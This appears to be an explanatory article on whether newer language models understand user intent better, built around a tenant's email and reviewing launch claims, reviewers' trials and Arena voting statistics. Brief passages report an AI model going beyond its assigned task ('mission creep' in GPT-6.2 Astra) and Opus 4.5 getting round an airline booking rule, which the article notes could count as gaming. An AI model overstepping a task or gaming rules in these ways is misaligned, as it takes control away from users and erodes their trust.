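# Do newer AI models understand what users mean better than older ones? The evidence and the problems of measuring it

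## What it means for a model to understand a request

Intent understanding is the degree to which a large language model's answers fit what a user wants from a request, including what the user has left unstated. A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many products now also let the models edit files or send messages. Developers release new models every few months and often say that the latest one understands what people mean better than the one before.

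Companies also state this aim in their official documents. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent rather than literal obedience to instructions. OpenAI also conceded that its current models do not yet fully match the new text. Such a document is good evidence of what a company is trying to build, but not that a given model comes closer to the aim than its predecessor did.

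Philosophers disagree about whether a language model understands anything in the way a person does, and comparing models does not settle that dispute. Testers can observe only a model's behaviour: the text it produces, including questions to the user, and the actions it takes in software. "Model B understands intent better than model A" is a claim about that behaviour, and a reader who believes that no program understands anything can still ask whether it is true.

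### Words, intent and goal

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and wants her deposit back. She has drafted a 200-word email in which she thanks the landlord for three pleasant years, describes the cleaning she did, recalls a phone call and mentions near the end that the law gives him until 14 March to return the money. She pastes the draft into a chatbot and types, "Can you shorten this email to my landlord?"

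The literal content of her prompt is what the words mean without context. Read this way, the prompt is a question about ability, and "Yes" would be a true and complete answer. Even if it is taken as a request to shorten the text, the wording doesn't specify the length, the tone, or which sentences must stay.

Her intent is what she wants from the request, whether or not she states it. She wants a version she can send this afternoon that sounds something like her and keeps the deadline. Her underlying goal, the reason she makes the request, is to get the deposit back on time. A formal letter or a call to a tenants' association might serve that goal better than any email, but she did not ask for either.

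*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, divides what a user wants more finely. It separates immediate desires, which a model should read "neither too literally nor too liberally", from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words to choose from, so offering only one reads the request too literally. Someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so a substantive rewrite reads the request too liberally. The document also describes "background desiderata", standards that an answer should meet even though the user might not mention them when asked to spell out her goals. For example, a programmer expects the model to stay in the programming language already in use. Similarly, the tenant expects her email to stay in English. Keeping the deadline is quite possibly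 another such standard, since she may not have considered that anyone would cut it.

### Meaning more than one says

Philosophers of language have long studied the gap between what people say and what they mean. H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study it systematically, and he coined the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer has to infer from context.

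Suppose the chatbot asks the tenant whether it may drop the sentence about 14 March, and she replies, "That date is the only thing he'll take seriously." Her reply is literally a remark about the landlord, but as an answer it means no. Grice explained that a hearer can infer this by assuming that people in conversation cooperate. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists his four maxims of cooperation: a contribution should be true, as informative as required, relevant and clear. Relevance matters most here. The tenant has just been asked a yes-or-no question, so her remark is presumably a reply to it. It bears on the question only if the landlord's attitude is a reason to keep or cut the sentence. Since she expects him to take only the date seriously, that is a reason to keep it, and the chatbot can infer that she wants it kept.

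An inference of this kind can be wrong even when the words are true. If she had added "but take it out, I'd rather stay on good terms", her remark about the landlord would still be true, but it would no longer imply "no". Linguists call this property cancelability, and experimenters can use it to separate what a hearer took from the words from what the hearer added.

Her opening question, "Can you shorten this?", is a slightly different case because it is a question used as a request, and Grice defined implicature for statements. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* places questions and commands outside his strict definition, though they resemble implicature in many ways. More important for testing, implicature covers only part of what a helpful reader has to supply. The tenant implied that she wanted the text shortened. She also wanted the deadline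 kept, but she conveyed nothing about it, so it would be a stretch to say she implied it. A model could therefore do very well on puzzles about implied meaning and still cut the sentence with the deadline.

### Following instructions and filling gaps

Instruction following means doing what a prompt explicitly states, including its constraints on form and content. If the tenant had written "Shorten this to under 80 words and keep the sentence with the 14 March deadline", a simple script could check the response by counting the words and searching for the date. Intent inference means working out from wording and context what the user wants but has not stated. With her actual prompt, the model has to infer this from the context. The email demands money from a landlord, and the date is the only part with legal force.

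Her prompt is underspecified, meaning it omits information needed to determine what would satisfy her. Nearly all requests omit something, but this is usually harmless because almost everyone would fill the gap in the same way. When people would fill it differently, a model can guess or ask. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to give a robust answer or a safe guess when intent is unclear, state their assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It also tells them to assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person wants, to avoid pestering users with trivial questions, and to take more care before irreversible actions.

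How sure a model should be before it guesses depends on how much trouble a question would cause and how much harm a mistake would do. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) assigns points to both in a game where a model builds structures out of coloured blocks from written instructions, some of which leave out a colour or a number. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking the speaker a question loses 5. A builder whose guess is right with probability *p* can expect 20*p* − 10 points from guessing, while one who asks and then builds correctly gets 5, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 0.75. For the tenant, answering a question takes a few seconds, while leaving out the deadline might mean weeks of waiting. That would push the threshold well above 75 per cent for the sentence about the deadline, though hardly for the choice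 between "Hi" and "Dear".

### Two answers to the tenant

Here is an answer that obeys the words:

> Dear Mr Berger, I moved out on 28 February and left the flat clean. Could you please return my deposit? Many thanks for three good years.

The shortened version leaves out the only sentence that put any pressure on the landlord. A checker who saw only the prompt would still pass it, because it is polite, correct and much shorter than the draft.

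A second answer does several things that the tenant did not ask for:

> Subject: Deposit due by 14 March. Dear Mr Berger, By law you have until 14 March to return my deposit. I moved out on 28 February and left the flat clean. Please let me know when you have made the transfer.

Below the email, the model adds a note saying that it has moved the deadline to the top, and that the draft gave the date as 14 March in one place and 15 March in another, so she should check it before sending. The word "shorten" does not cover a new subject line, a new order or a check for contradictions, but most tenants in her position would probably prefer this answer.

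The second answer is also slightly colder than the draft, and a tenant who hopes for a reference from Mr Berger might mind. A model can also infer too much. If it turned the email into a threat of legal action, it would serve the user's underlying goal, as it construed that goal, at the expense of the user's intent. Sending the email without being asked would be worse. OpenAI forbids that kind of step in the 2025 document. For instance, a model may advise a user about a difficult colleague but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. In a passage from the October 2026 revision, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI faults both literal-minded models and "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A departure from the user's words therefore counts in a model's favour only if the user would accept it, and people can disagree about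 that even with the whole conversation in front of them.

### Why a good answer is weak evidence

A model that keeps the tenant's deadline may not have worked out what she needed. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) points out that a successful answer is ambiguous evidence, because the wording may resemble examples from training, the task may fit a familiar template, or the prompt may contain cues that usually go with a conventional reply. For example, shortened business emails tend to keep dates and sums of money. A model that had learned this habit would keep the tenant's deadline, but it would also keep the date of a phone call she would rather leave out. A tester has to vary the request to find out whether the model is following the habit or inferring what she needs, and Kunievsky and Evans build their formal definition of intent comprehension on this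 idea.

In the block-building game, a model could fill in one speaker's missing details correctly by applying a default. When an instruction leaves out the colour, the natural default is the colour of the structure just built. One of the game's two speakers omits details only when that kind of guess is right. With her, the three models tested (GPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025) filled the gap in the expected way in 89 to 98 per cent of cases. But a builder that always applied the default, regardless of the speaker, would have got all twelve of her incomplete instructions right. With the other speaker, who omits details carelessly, it would have got four out of twelve right. A test using only the first speaker therefore can't distinguish a model that understands her intentions from one that just applies the default.

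Lucky defaults matter especially when one model replaces another. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks by leaving some out of the prompt and checking whether the output met them anyway. Models often guessed the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and behaviour that no one had specified was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. If the old model had always kept the dates in a user's emails and the new one dropped them, she would say that the new model understands her less well, though the only difference might be a changed default.

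Measuring how well a model infers intent requires separating its understanding of a request from its skill in carrying it out. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec distinguishes misunderstanding a task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files, from execution errors, where the model may understand the task and still get something wrong, such as a medication dose. A model that includes the tenant's deadline but miscopies it as 14 May has made an execution error. A newer model may also write a more graceful email, and please the tenant more, without understanding her request any better. According to thezvi, the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec merges the two kinds of error into a single category of failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate.

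One way to do so is to give the model the same task with nothing left out. All three models in the block game built more than 95 per cent of the fully specified structures correctly, so Bila and colleagues could rule out poor building skills as the main reason for errors on the incomplete ones. The same comparison works for the email. In a hypothetical test, model A might keep the deadline in 97 of 100 trials when the tenant writes "keep the deadline" and in 60 when she does not, while model B keeps it in 98 and 85. The ability to follow the written instruction would explain almost none of B's 25-point lead when that instruction is missing. Better inference or a stronger habit of keeping dates might explain the rest.

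### What a comparison has to fix

The claim "Model B understands intent better than model A" is too vague to test. A testable version is that a particular judge accepts B's answers more often than A's for particular users, requests and settings. Changing the judge, users, requests or settings can change the result.

A test's results depend on its users because people leave out different things. A housing lawyer who pastes in the same draft will probably name the deadline, and a tenant writing in her second language may phrase the request in a way that one model handles and another does not. The results also depend on the requests, because prompts that state every constraint test instruction following, whatever the test is called, while vague prompts test how well a model guesses what is missing or asks about it.

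Settings include the harness, which is the software around a model. It consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), tools, memory and configuration. If B's harness has stored last week's conversation about the deposit and A's has not, B may keep the deadline because it had more information. Settings also include the rules of the test. A model that tends to ask before it cuts will do badly if nobody is there to reply. To avoid this, some researchers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. Bila and colleagues had a small OpenAI model answer the builder's questions briefly and always correctly, which real tenants do not reliably do.

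Someone must also judge the answers. The tenant knows best what she wanted, but she is rarely available for thousands of trials, so testers usually rely on a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. Hers might require that the email be under half its old length, mention 14 March and contain no new threats. The grader is often a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Model judges make large tests possible. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, used them to grade answers from 16 models to 2,360 prompts based on the published behaviour documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

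Rubrics and model judges also make mistakes. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a check in which people label sample answers as compliant or not, and the company compares those labels with the rubric's results. When the two disagree, the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label may be wrong. Even a rubric that passes this check can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test that scores shortened emails by word count has high construct validity as a measure of brevity but very little as a measure of intent understanding, because every email could omit Mr Berger's deadline without changing the score.

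## What developers announce and what testers report

When developers say that a model understands people better, they usually say so in its launch post. OpenAI did this in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Google did it in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), and Anthropic followed within a week with *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* covers a June 2026 update to ChatGPT's most-used model. The newest claims, from November 2026, appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and in customers' testimonials for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together with Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi), a post on the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, summarises those testimonials.

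| Date | Model | Claim | Evidence offered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | GPT‑4.5 | Better understanding of "what humans mean" | Testers' votes between its answers and GPT‑4o's; one pair of replies |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Much better at working out context and intent, with "less prompting" | General benchmarks (standard tests of ability) |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | It "gets it" | Reports from staff and customers |
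| 23 April 2026 | GPT‑5.5 | "Better at understanding intent" | Early testers' reports; a customer-service benchmark |
| June 2026 | GPT‑5.5 Instant (update) | Better at identifying "the underlying goal behind a question" | No measurement in press reports |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Understands the user's intent | Customers' testimonials |
| November 2026 | GPT‑6.2 Sol | "Intuitive to collaborate with" | Many OpenAI employees use it by default |

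### The evidence in the announcements

In OpenAI's example for GPT‑4.5, a user writes, "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test." GPT‑4.5 replies in four sentences, expresses sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk or needs a distraction. The older GPT‑4o gives six numbered pieces of advice, starting with an analysis of what went wrong. The user hasn't asked for anything, so both models have to guess what the user wants, and GPT‑4.5's guess is easier to correct. But OpenAI picked the example, and one pair of replies can't show how often the newer model guesses better. Testers preferred GPT‑4.5's answers more often than GPT‑4o's, though people can prefer an answer for reasons other than feeling understood.

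Google claims that people get what they need from Gemini 3 with less prompting, which would be easy to check by counting the messages they send before they are satisfied. Hassabis and colleagues give no such count. Their figures come from science and mathematics exams, tests of factual accuracy and coding, and a leaderboard based on users' votes. A model could improve on all of these without understanding vague requests any better.

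Anthropic relied on reports from people who had used Claude Opus 4.5. Employees who tried it before its release said it handled ambiguity without hand-holding. One customer, which was adding the model to an assistant called Notion Agent, praised how well it interprets "what users actually want". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so their praise can't show how common that experience was. In *Behind the model launch*, about the later Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that early testers' feedback also helps it decide which version to ship, and that some of the feedback was critical.

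The testimonials for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have a further problem, since thezvi describes them as "still AI-written". TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes a fairly specific one about Fable 5.2 from Tom Pritchard, an engineer at Shopify. He says the model is good at refining a loose idea, and within a few turns he can almost always tell it to go ahead. This is close to what intent inference means in practice, but Pritchard doesn't say how many turns an older model needed.

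For GPT‑5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It also describes an informal test by Dan Shipper, the head of Every, which publishes newsletters about AI. Shipper had spent days debugging an app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. He then gave the broken version to two models to see whether they would produce a similar rewrite. GPT‑5.5 did, but GPT‑5.4 did not. This is better evidence than a testimonial because both models were given the same task and a person had already found a good answer. But it is only one task, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each model had. Finding the right fix also depends on engineering skill, perhaps more than on understanding what Shipper wanted.

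OpenAI also links the claim to a score. GPT‑5.5 reached 98.0 per cent on Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service test in which GPT‑4.1 played the user. The company says GPT‑5.5 understands the intent of the task better than its predecessors. But the test also requires the model to use tools and follow procedures, so the score doesn't isolate how well it understands the customer.

The most direct claim was about GPT‑5.5 Instant. Hall, in 9to5Mac, quotes OpenAI as saying the model is better at understanding "the intent behind a question". Engadget's *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context* reports that OpenAI had given figures when the model became ChatGPT's default in May, including 37.3 per cent fewer factual errors. None of the three press reports gives a figure for how well the model understands users' goals. Such a figure would be harder to produce, because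 a checker can look up a fact but would have to ask users what they wanted.

A new model can also do worse in ways that the headline claims leave out. A week after announcing GPT‑6.2 Sol, OpenAI released a version tuned for conversation in ordinary ChatGPT as GPT‑6.2, and reported a higher score on difficult instructions. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* notes that, according to the accompanying evaluation report, the model's success rate fell from 60.6 to 48.6 per cent when users legitimately asked it to depart from OpenAI's default behaviour. For instance, a user who asks it to defend one view on a controversial subject is now more likely to get the opposing arguments too.

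### Reviewers' own trials

Independent reviewers have less reason than developers to praise a model, but few compare it directly with its predecessor. Willison (2025), a programmer, did so by accident, as he describes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Over a weekend, a preview of Opus 4.5 did most of the work on a new version of one of his software tools, which involved changes to 39 files. His access expired on Sunday evening with a few problems unsolved, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

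Willison says he can't be confident that his tasks could reveal a meaningful difference between the models. He doesn't conclude that they are equally good. The older model took over code that the newer one had already reorganised, and the remaining problems may have been easier. Another few hours with Opus 4.5 afterwards would have helped to show whether they were. His experience is still a useful warning, because without the interruption he might well have credited the new model with a pace that the old one could match.

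In TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, the reviewer Eric Hal Schwartz asked GPT-6.2 for five weekday dinners for two on a $65 budget. Every meal had to take less than 30 minutes and contain no dairy or seafood. Wednesday's dinner had to use Monday's leftovers, Friday's dinner had to be vegetarian, and everything perishable had to be used up by the end of the week. GPT-6.2 planned chicken bowls for Monday and chicken wraps for Wednesday. Schwartz then said that Wednesday's dinner had to be portable and eaten cold. He didn't repeat the other conditions, but the model still followed them. It also handled a change to a schedule of Saturday errands when he moved a haircut forward by an hour.

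Nearly all of this was instruction following, because Schwartz had stated the conditions himself. The closest thing to intent inference was the model's advice to store Wednesday's chicken separately so nobody would eat it on Monday. He recalled that earlier models had dropped conditions in tasks like these, but he didn't run one for comparison. He also conceded that two successful exercises hardly prove the model reliable.

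He had compared GPT‑4.5 directly with GPT‑4o in a 2025 TechRadar article, *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*. In one test, he told both models that he was bored of pasta and wanted an easy dinner. GPT‑4.5 gave him a short recipe for salmon with broccoli, while GPT‑4o's shrimp and vegetables needed several pans and a long list of ingredients. He thought GPT‑4.5 picked up unstated preferences better, but that a user might never notice without seeing the answers side by side. He also showed three friends a poem from each model without telling them which was which, and two preferred GPT‑4.5's. If the friends had chosen at random, there would still have been a 50% chance of at least two picking GPT‑4.5's poem.

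Even a careful comparison can fail to separate two models if the tasks are too easy or too hard for both. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*, a reviewer gave GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2 identical photographs and prompts. GPT‑6.2 had scored 71.7 per cent on OpenAI's test of image understanding, and GPT‑6 had scored 47.4. In the reviewer's holiday photographs, both models recognised the Portuguese town of Cascais and mistook a rock arch in France for one in Portugal. Both also saw the humour in a church sign asking visitors to stop asking staff where Dracula's grave is. These results suggest that a large gain on a test can be hard to notice in ordinary use, though they don't contradict OpenAI's scores.

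### The dispute over GPT‑6.2 Astra

GPT‑6.2 Astra, the more powerful of OpenAI's two November models, was received much less favorably than the chat model Schwartz tried. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* confirms that the chat model is a version of Sol, so his success with dinner plans has little bearing on Astra.

thezvi wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. He also complained of "mission creep", in which the model goes beyond the task it was given. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Every's 30-person team had tried Astra on its own work before the release, and nobody loved it. The team found that it stopped too soon when building complete software products, and called it "a real step back for writing".

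Two months earlier, Every had judged GPT‑6 Astra more favorably. Katie Parrott, one of its writers, reported that the team would try that model for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, and keep Claude Fable 5.1 for complicated products. The team had therefore recommended one version for writing before finding the next one worse at it. A general dislike of OpenAI can't easily explain this, especially as Every's chief executive had praised GPT‑5.5. The verdict still reflects the work and taste of one company.

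Other users were happy with GPT‑6.2 Astra. One used it to finish a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Another thought it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models, with worse judgement but much clearer writing, which seems to conflict with Every's view. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that early testers in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, needed fewer rounds of revision. Several people preferred to have another model assign Astra its tasks, and one advised telling that model to keep Astra "out of the weeds".

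Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. Astra doesn't have to infer much when it works on a mathematical proof, which has a clear standard of success, or when it takes instructions from a supervising model, which can spell out what it wants. Someone who wants an essay or a whole product leaves far more unsaid. Most of the favourable reactions also compare Astra with Claude rather than with GPT‑6 Astra, so they are weak evidence on whether OpenAI's newer model understands people better than its older one.

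### What impressions can catch

Users had already disagreed in March 2026 about whether GPT‑5.4 was good at "solving for your intent". In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, thezvi nevertheless trusts user reports more than benchmarks for comparing the best models. He thinks people have to use the models, gather others' experiences and work through the contradictions.

Users can notice failures that nobody expected, whereas the makers of a test have to decide in advance what counts as success. If a model shortened a tenant's email and kept the deadline but made it sound like a threat, she would see the problem at once. A rubric that covered only length and the date would miss it. She also has a reason to read closely, because her deposit depends on the result.

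A pass-or-fail score can also miss unexpected successes. In one of tau2-bench's airline tasks, the model plays an agent whose customer has a basic economy ticket and wants to change flights. The expected response is to refuse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a way to make the change within the rules, by first moving the customer to a higher cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but Anthropic considered it a real help to the customer. The company also concedes that finding a way around a rule could count as gaming it in other contexts. A person reading the conversation can weigh both views.

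Users also try longer and less precisely specified tasks than most tests contain. Ball (2026), in *Joy & Curiosity #99*, writes that benchmark numbers don't capture what changed with Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra. He told a model to test a piece of software from end to end, said he didn't care how, and asked for "irrefutable proof", suggesting a video "or something". About thirty minutes later he had a 47-second recording in which the model clicked through everything it had built, which delighted him. He doesn't report giving the same request to an older model.

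### What distorts them

Reviewers usually know which model they are using and what its developer has promised. OpenAI's description of GPT‑4.5 made Schwartz think of a friend who would give you a book of poetry, so he first asked the model for a poem. If a launch post influences both the task a reviewer chooses and how they read the answer, a favorable review partly reflects the post.

Attachment to an old model can have the opposite effect and make a new one seem worse. When OpenAI introduced GPT‑5 in 2025, so many users complained that the company restored access to an older model. The Week's *GPT-5* cites Dylan Freedman of the New York Times, who thought some of the unhappiness came from users' attachment to the older chatbot's warmth. It wasn't clear to him that the new version was worse. Some of those users may have missed the familiar tone and said that the new model didn't understand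 them.

The choice of task matters even when the reviewer is fair. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a mother of three asked for a website to organise her household. Her prompt described the calendar, the meal planner and the chore tracker in detail and told the model not to ask follow-up questions. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have noticed a missing detail or asked a useful question about it.

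Reviewing GPT‑6 Astra in *its just a model*, jmduke says he made no formal comparison with Fable 5.1 and only tried a few problems he was working on. Testers who don't run the old model again have to rely on memory, and an irritating failure is easier to remember than a dozen adequate answers. Suppose an old model keeps the tenant's deadline in 60 per cent of attempts, and she remembers a time it didn't. If a new model has the same success rate, she will probably think it is better than the old one whenever it keeps the deadline.

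Early access can also influence what testers report. They may have only a weekend with a model, as Willison did, and may hope to be invited to the next preview, though Every's verdict on Astra shows that early access doesn't guarantee praise. Differences in set-up can affect the result too. One of Astra's admirers liked how it handled open-ended questions but wondered whether it did better only because it lacked the memory and other context that his Claude had built up.

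### How a tester could improve the evidence

Willison recommends keeping a collection of tasks that current models fail and trying them on later ones, a tip he credits to Ethan Mollick. He would also like developers to publish prompts that fail on the old model and succeed on the new one. Such collections can reveal only improvements, so a tester who wants to know whether a model has become worse also has to save tasks that the old model handled well. Because an earlier failure may have been bad luck, testers should also run the old model again alongside the new one.

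Willison (2026) used one saved prompt, a request to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, to compare GPT‑6 Astra with three older OpenAI models. He varied the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Astra's pelicans were much better, and even the best one from GPT‑5.6 Sol looked like a collection of abstract shapes. Because he tried different settings, a single unlucky one probably doesn't explain the gap, but the prompt tests drawing rather than understanding of intent.

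Someone testing how well models understand intent could do the same with the tenant's email, but would need to run it more than once. The two hypothetical models from earlier keep the deadline in 60 and 85 per cent of attempts when she doesn't mention it. If she tries each model once, there is a 57 per cent chance that both keep the deadline or both drop it, and a 9 per cent chance that only the worse model keeps it. With 20 attempts each, in fresh conversations, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the better model keeps it more often. Those attempts would still test only one email, so she should also include other requests that she actually makes.

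Hiding the models' names keeps a tester's expectations from influencing her choice. A friend could remove the names, shuffle each pair of answers and ask her which one she would send. She would need more than a handful of pairs, because small tests can show a preference by chance. With ten pairs and no real preference, she would still have about a one in eighteen chance of choosing the newer model at least eight times.

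The format of an answer is also a clue to which model wrote it. GPT‑4o answered with a numbered list both in OpenAI's example about the failed test and when Schwartz asked it about an Oscar winner, so a tester who had seen one of those answers could probably recognise the model in the other. Asking both models for plain paragraphs would make that harder, but it would also remove one of the choices the test is meant to judge, since understanding a request includes knowing when someone doesn't want a list. It may be better to let the models choose their own format and find a judge who hasn't used either one.

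## Votes between two models' answers

In a blind pairwise comparison, a tester picks one of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Developers and public websites collect these votes in large numbers, so luck affects the result much less than in a test of ten pairs. The best-known site is Arena. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, became a company called LMArena, and took its present name on 28 January 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*.

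### From one vote to a rating

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a user types a prompt and two models answer it anonymously. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes for the better answer, and it draws a new pair for the next vote. Votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model one number for its strength and calculates the chance of a win from the gap between two numbers. On the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use, the formula is:

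P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is A's rating minus B's. With equal ratings, each model has a 50 per cent chance of winning the vote. A lead of 100 points gives A a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 200 points gives it 76 per cent. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64 per cent of votes and B beats C equally often, the formula predicts that A would beat C in 76 per cent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the assumptions behind the ranking. It is a strong assumption for intent, because one model may be better at guessing what tenants want and another at guessing what programmers want, and a single score for each model can't capture that difference.

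### GPT‑4.5's lead over GPT‑4o

OpenAI based its claim that GPT‑4.5 better understands what people mean on votes by its own testers. It published three win rates, and DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* matches them to the types of request. Solving the formula above for *D* gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*P* / (1 − *P*)) for a win rate *P*.

| Type of request | GPT‑4.5's win rate over GPT‑4o | Equivalent gap in Elo points |
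|---|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 |
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 |

The conversion treats every vote that GPT‑4.5 didn't win as a win for GPT‑4o. OpenAI defines its figure as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT‑4.5 and doesn't mention ties, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

For a single everyday request, a 57 per cent chance that a user will prefer GPT‑4.5's answer is only a little better than a coin toss. If that chance applied to each of her next five requests, she would still have a 37 per cent chance of preferring GPT‑4o's answer in most of them. Her own chance may also be quite different from the average. The average would be the same if 57 of 100 users always preferred the new model and the other 43 always preferred the old one, and those 43 would be better off keeping the old one.

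In a small public poll by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, however, people chose between outputs of the two models, and GPT‑4o won four of the five rounds (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Five rounds are too few to overturn OpenAI's figures, because even a model with a 57 per cent chance of winning each round would lose at least four of five about one time in nine.

### The arena in 2026

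On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, so voters would be expected to prefer it in about 51 of 100 direct comparisons. GPT‑4.5 was 96th. A version of GPT‑4o from March 2025, a month after GPT‑4.5's release, was 101st, while a version from August 2024 was 251st. The size of GPT‑4.5's improvement over GPT‑4o therefore depends heavily on which version of GPT‑4o is used for the comparison.

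Newer models don't always rank higher. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, had 1,503 points in November, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Perhaps the newer model is no better at working out what people want in a chat, or most chat requests may now be too easy to show a difference between the two, as the holiday photographs were for GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2.

Arena also ranks models on particular kinds of prompt. Local AI Master lists Instruction Following among the categories in 2026. The name can mislead, because voters still choose the answer they prefer, and nobody has to check whether either answer met every instruction. The category also does not isolate how well models infer intent. On its separate board for image generation, Arena began reducing the number of "noisy or underspecified prompts" in February 2026 to make the rankings more reliable, according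 to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This is sensible for comparing image quality, but it removes some of the prompts most relevant to intent, because a model most needs to infer what someone wants when the request is vague.

### The author of the prompt as judge

The person who wrote the prompt usually judges the answers, which is a great strength of these votes. If the tenant pasted her email into Arena, she could reject a version that dropped the deadline, even if her instructions never mentioned it. Arena used to let other people on its Discord server vote on a user's video, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can.

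Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list of questions.

Still, a visitor who types a riddle to see which model is cleverer has less at stake than a tenant who wants her money back. Arena has recently moved closer to ordinary use by turning some of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. It has done this with 10 per cent of those chats since March 2026, and it began counting the votes in May. These users have already been talking to a model, and their requests tend to be longer and harder. But they favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them.

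### Length, format and tone

A voter who knows what she wanted can still judge the answers on other qualities. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* says that success in the arena takes whatever skills produce "an appealing application that functions as the user intended it to". An attractive page can win a vote even if a plainer one did more of what the user asked.

Length has an especially clear effect. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the arena, added four features of style to the Bradley–Terry calculation: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the calculation uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. It then estimates how much of a model's success is associated with its style and how much remains.

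Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three formatting features had one above 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the differences by their standard deviation, as statisticians usually do, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. That advantage is nearly as large as GPT‑4.5's published lead on everyday requests. Adjusting for length and formatting moved the small model Grok‑2‑mini from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

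Length may not explain GPT‑4.5's lead. In OpenAI's example about the failed test, GPT‑4.5 gave the much shorter reply, so a preference for length would have counted against it. But OpenAI published no figures that adjust for style.

Style control creates its own problem when the question is about intent. LMSYS concedes that longer answers may also have better content, since explaining one's reasoning takes space. Length and format can also be part of what the user wants. When someone asks for a text she can read aloud at a wedding, a model that leaves out the bullet points has understood her, but the calculation may attribute that choice to style and give the model less credit for it. The adjusted ranking can therefore undervalue a model that picks the right form for each request. Since the unadjusted ranking rewards padding, it makes sense to look at both.

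Tone raises the same difficulty. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, but warned that positive answers may also be better ones. Arena found that style affects votes on search answers differently, and in August 2025 made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. None of these features measures whether an answer tells users what they hope to hear.

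### The GPT‑4o update that users liked

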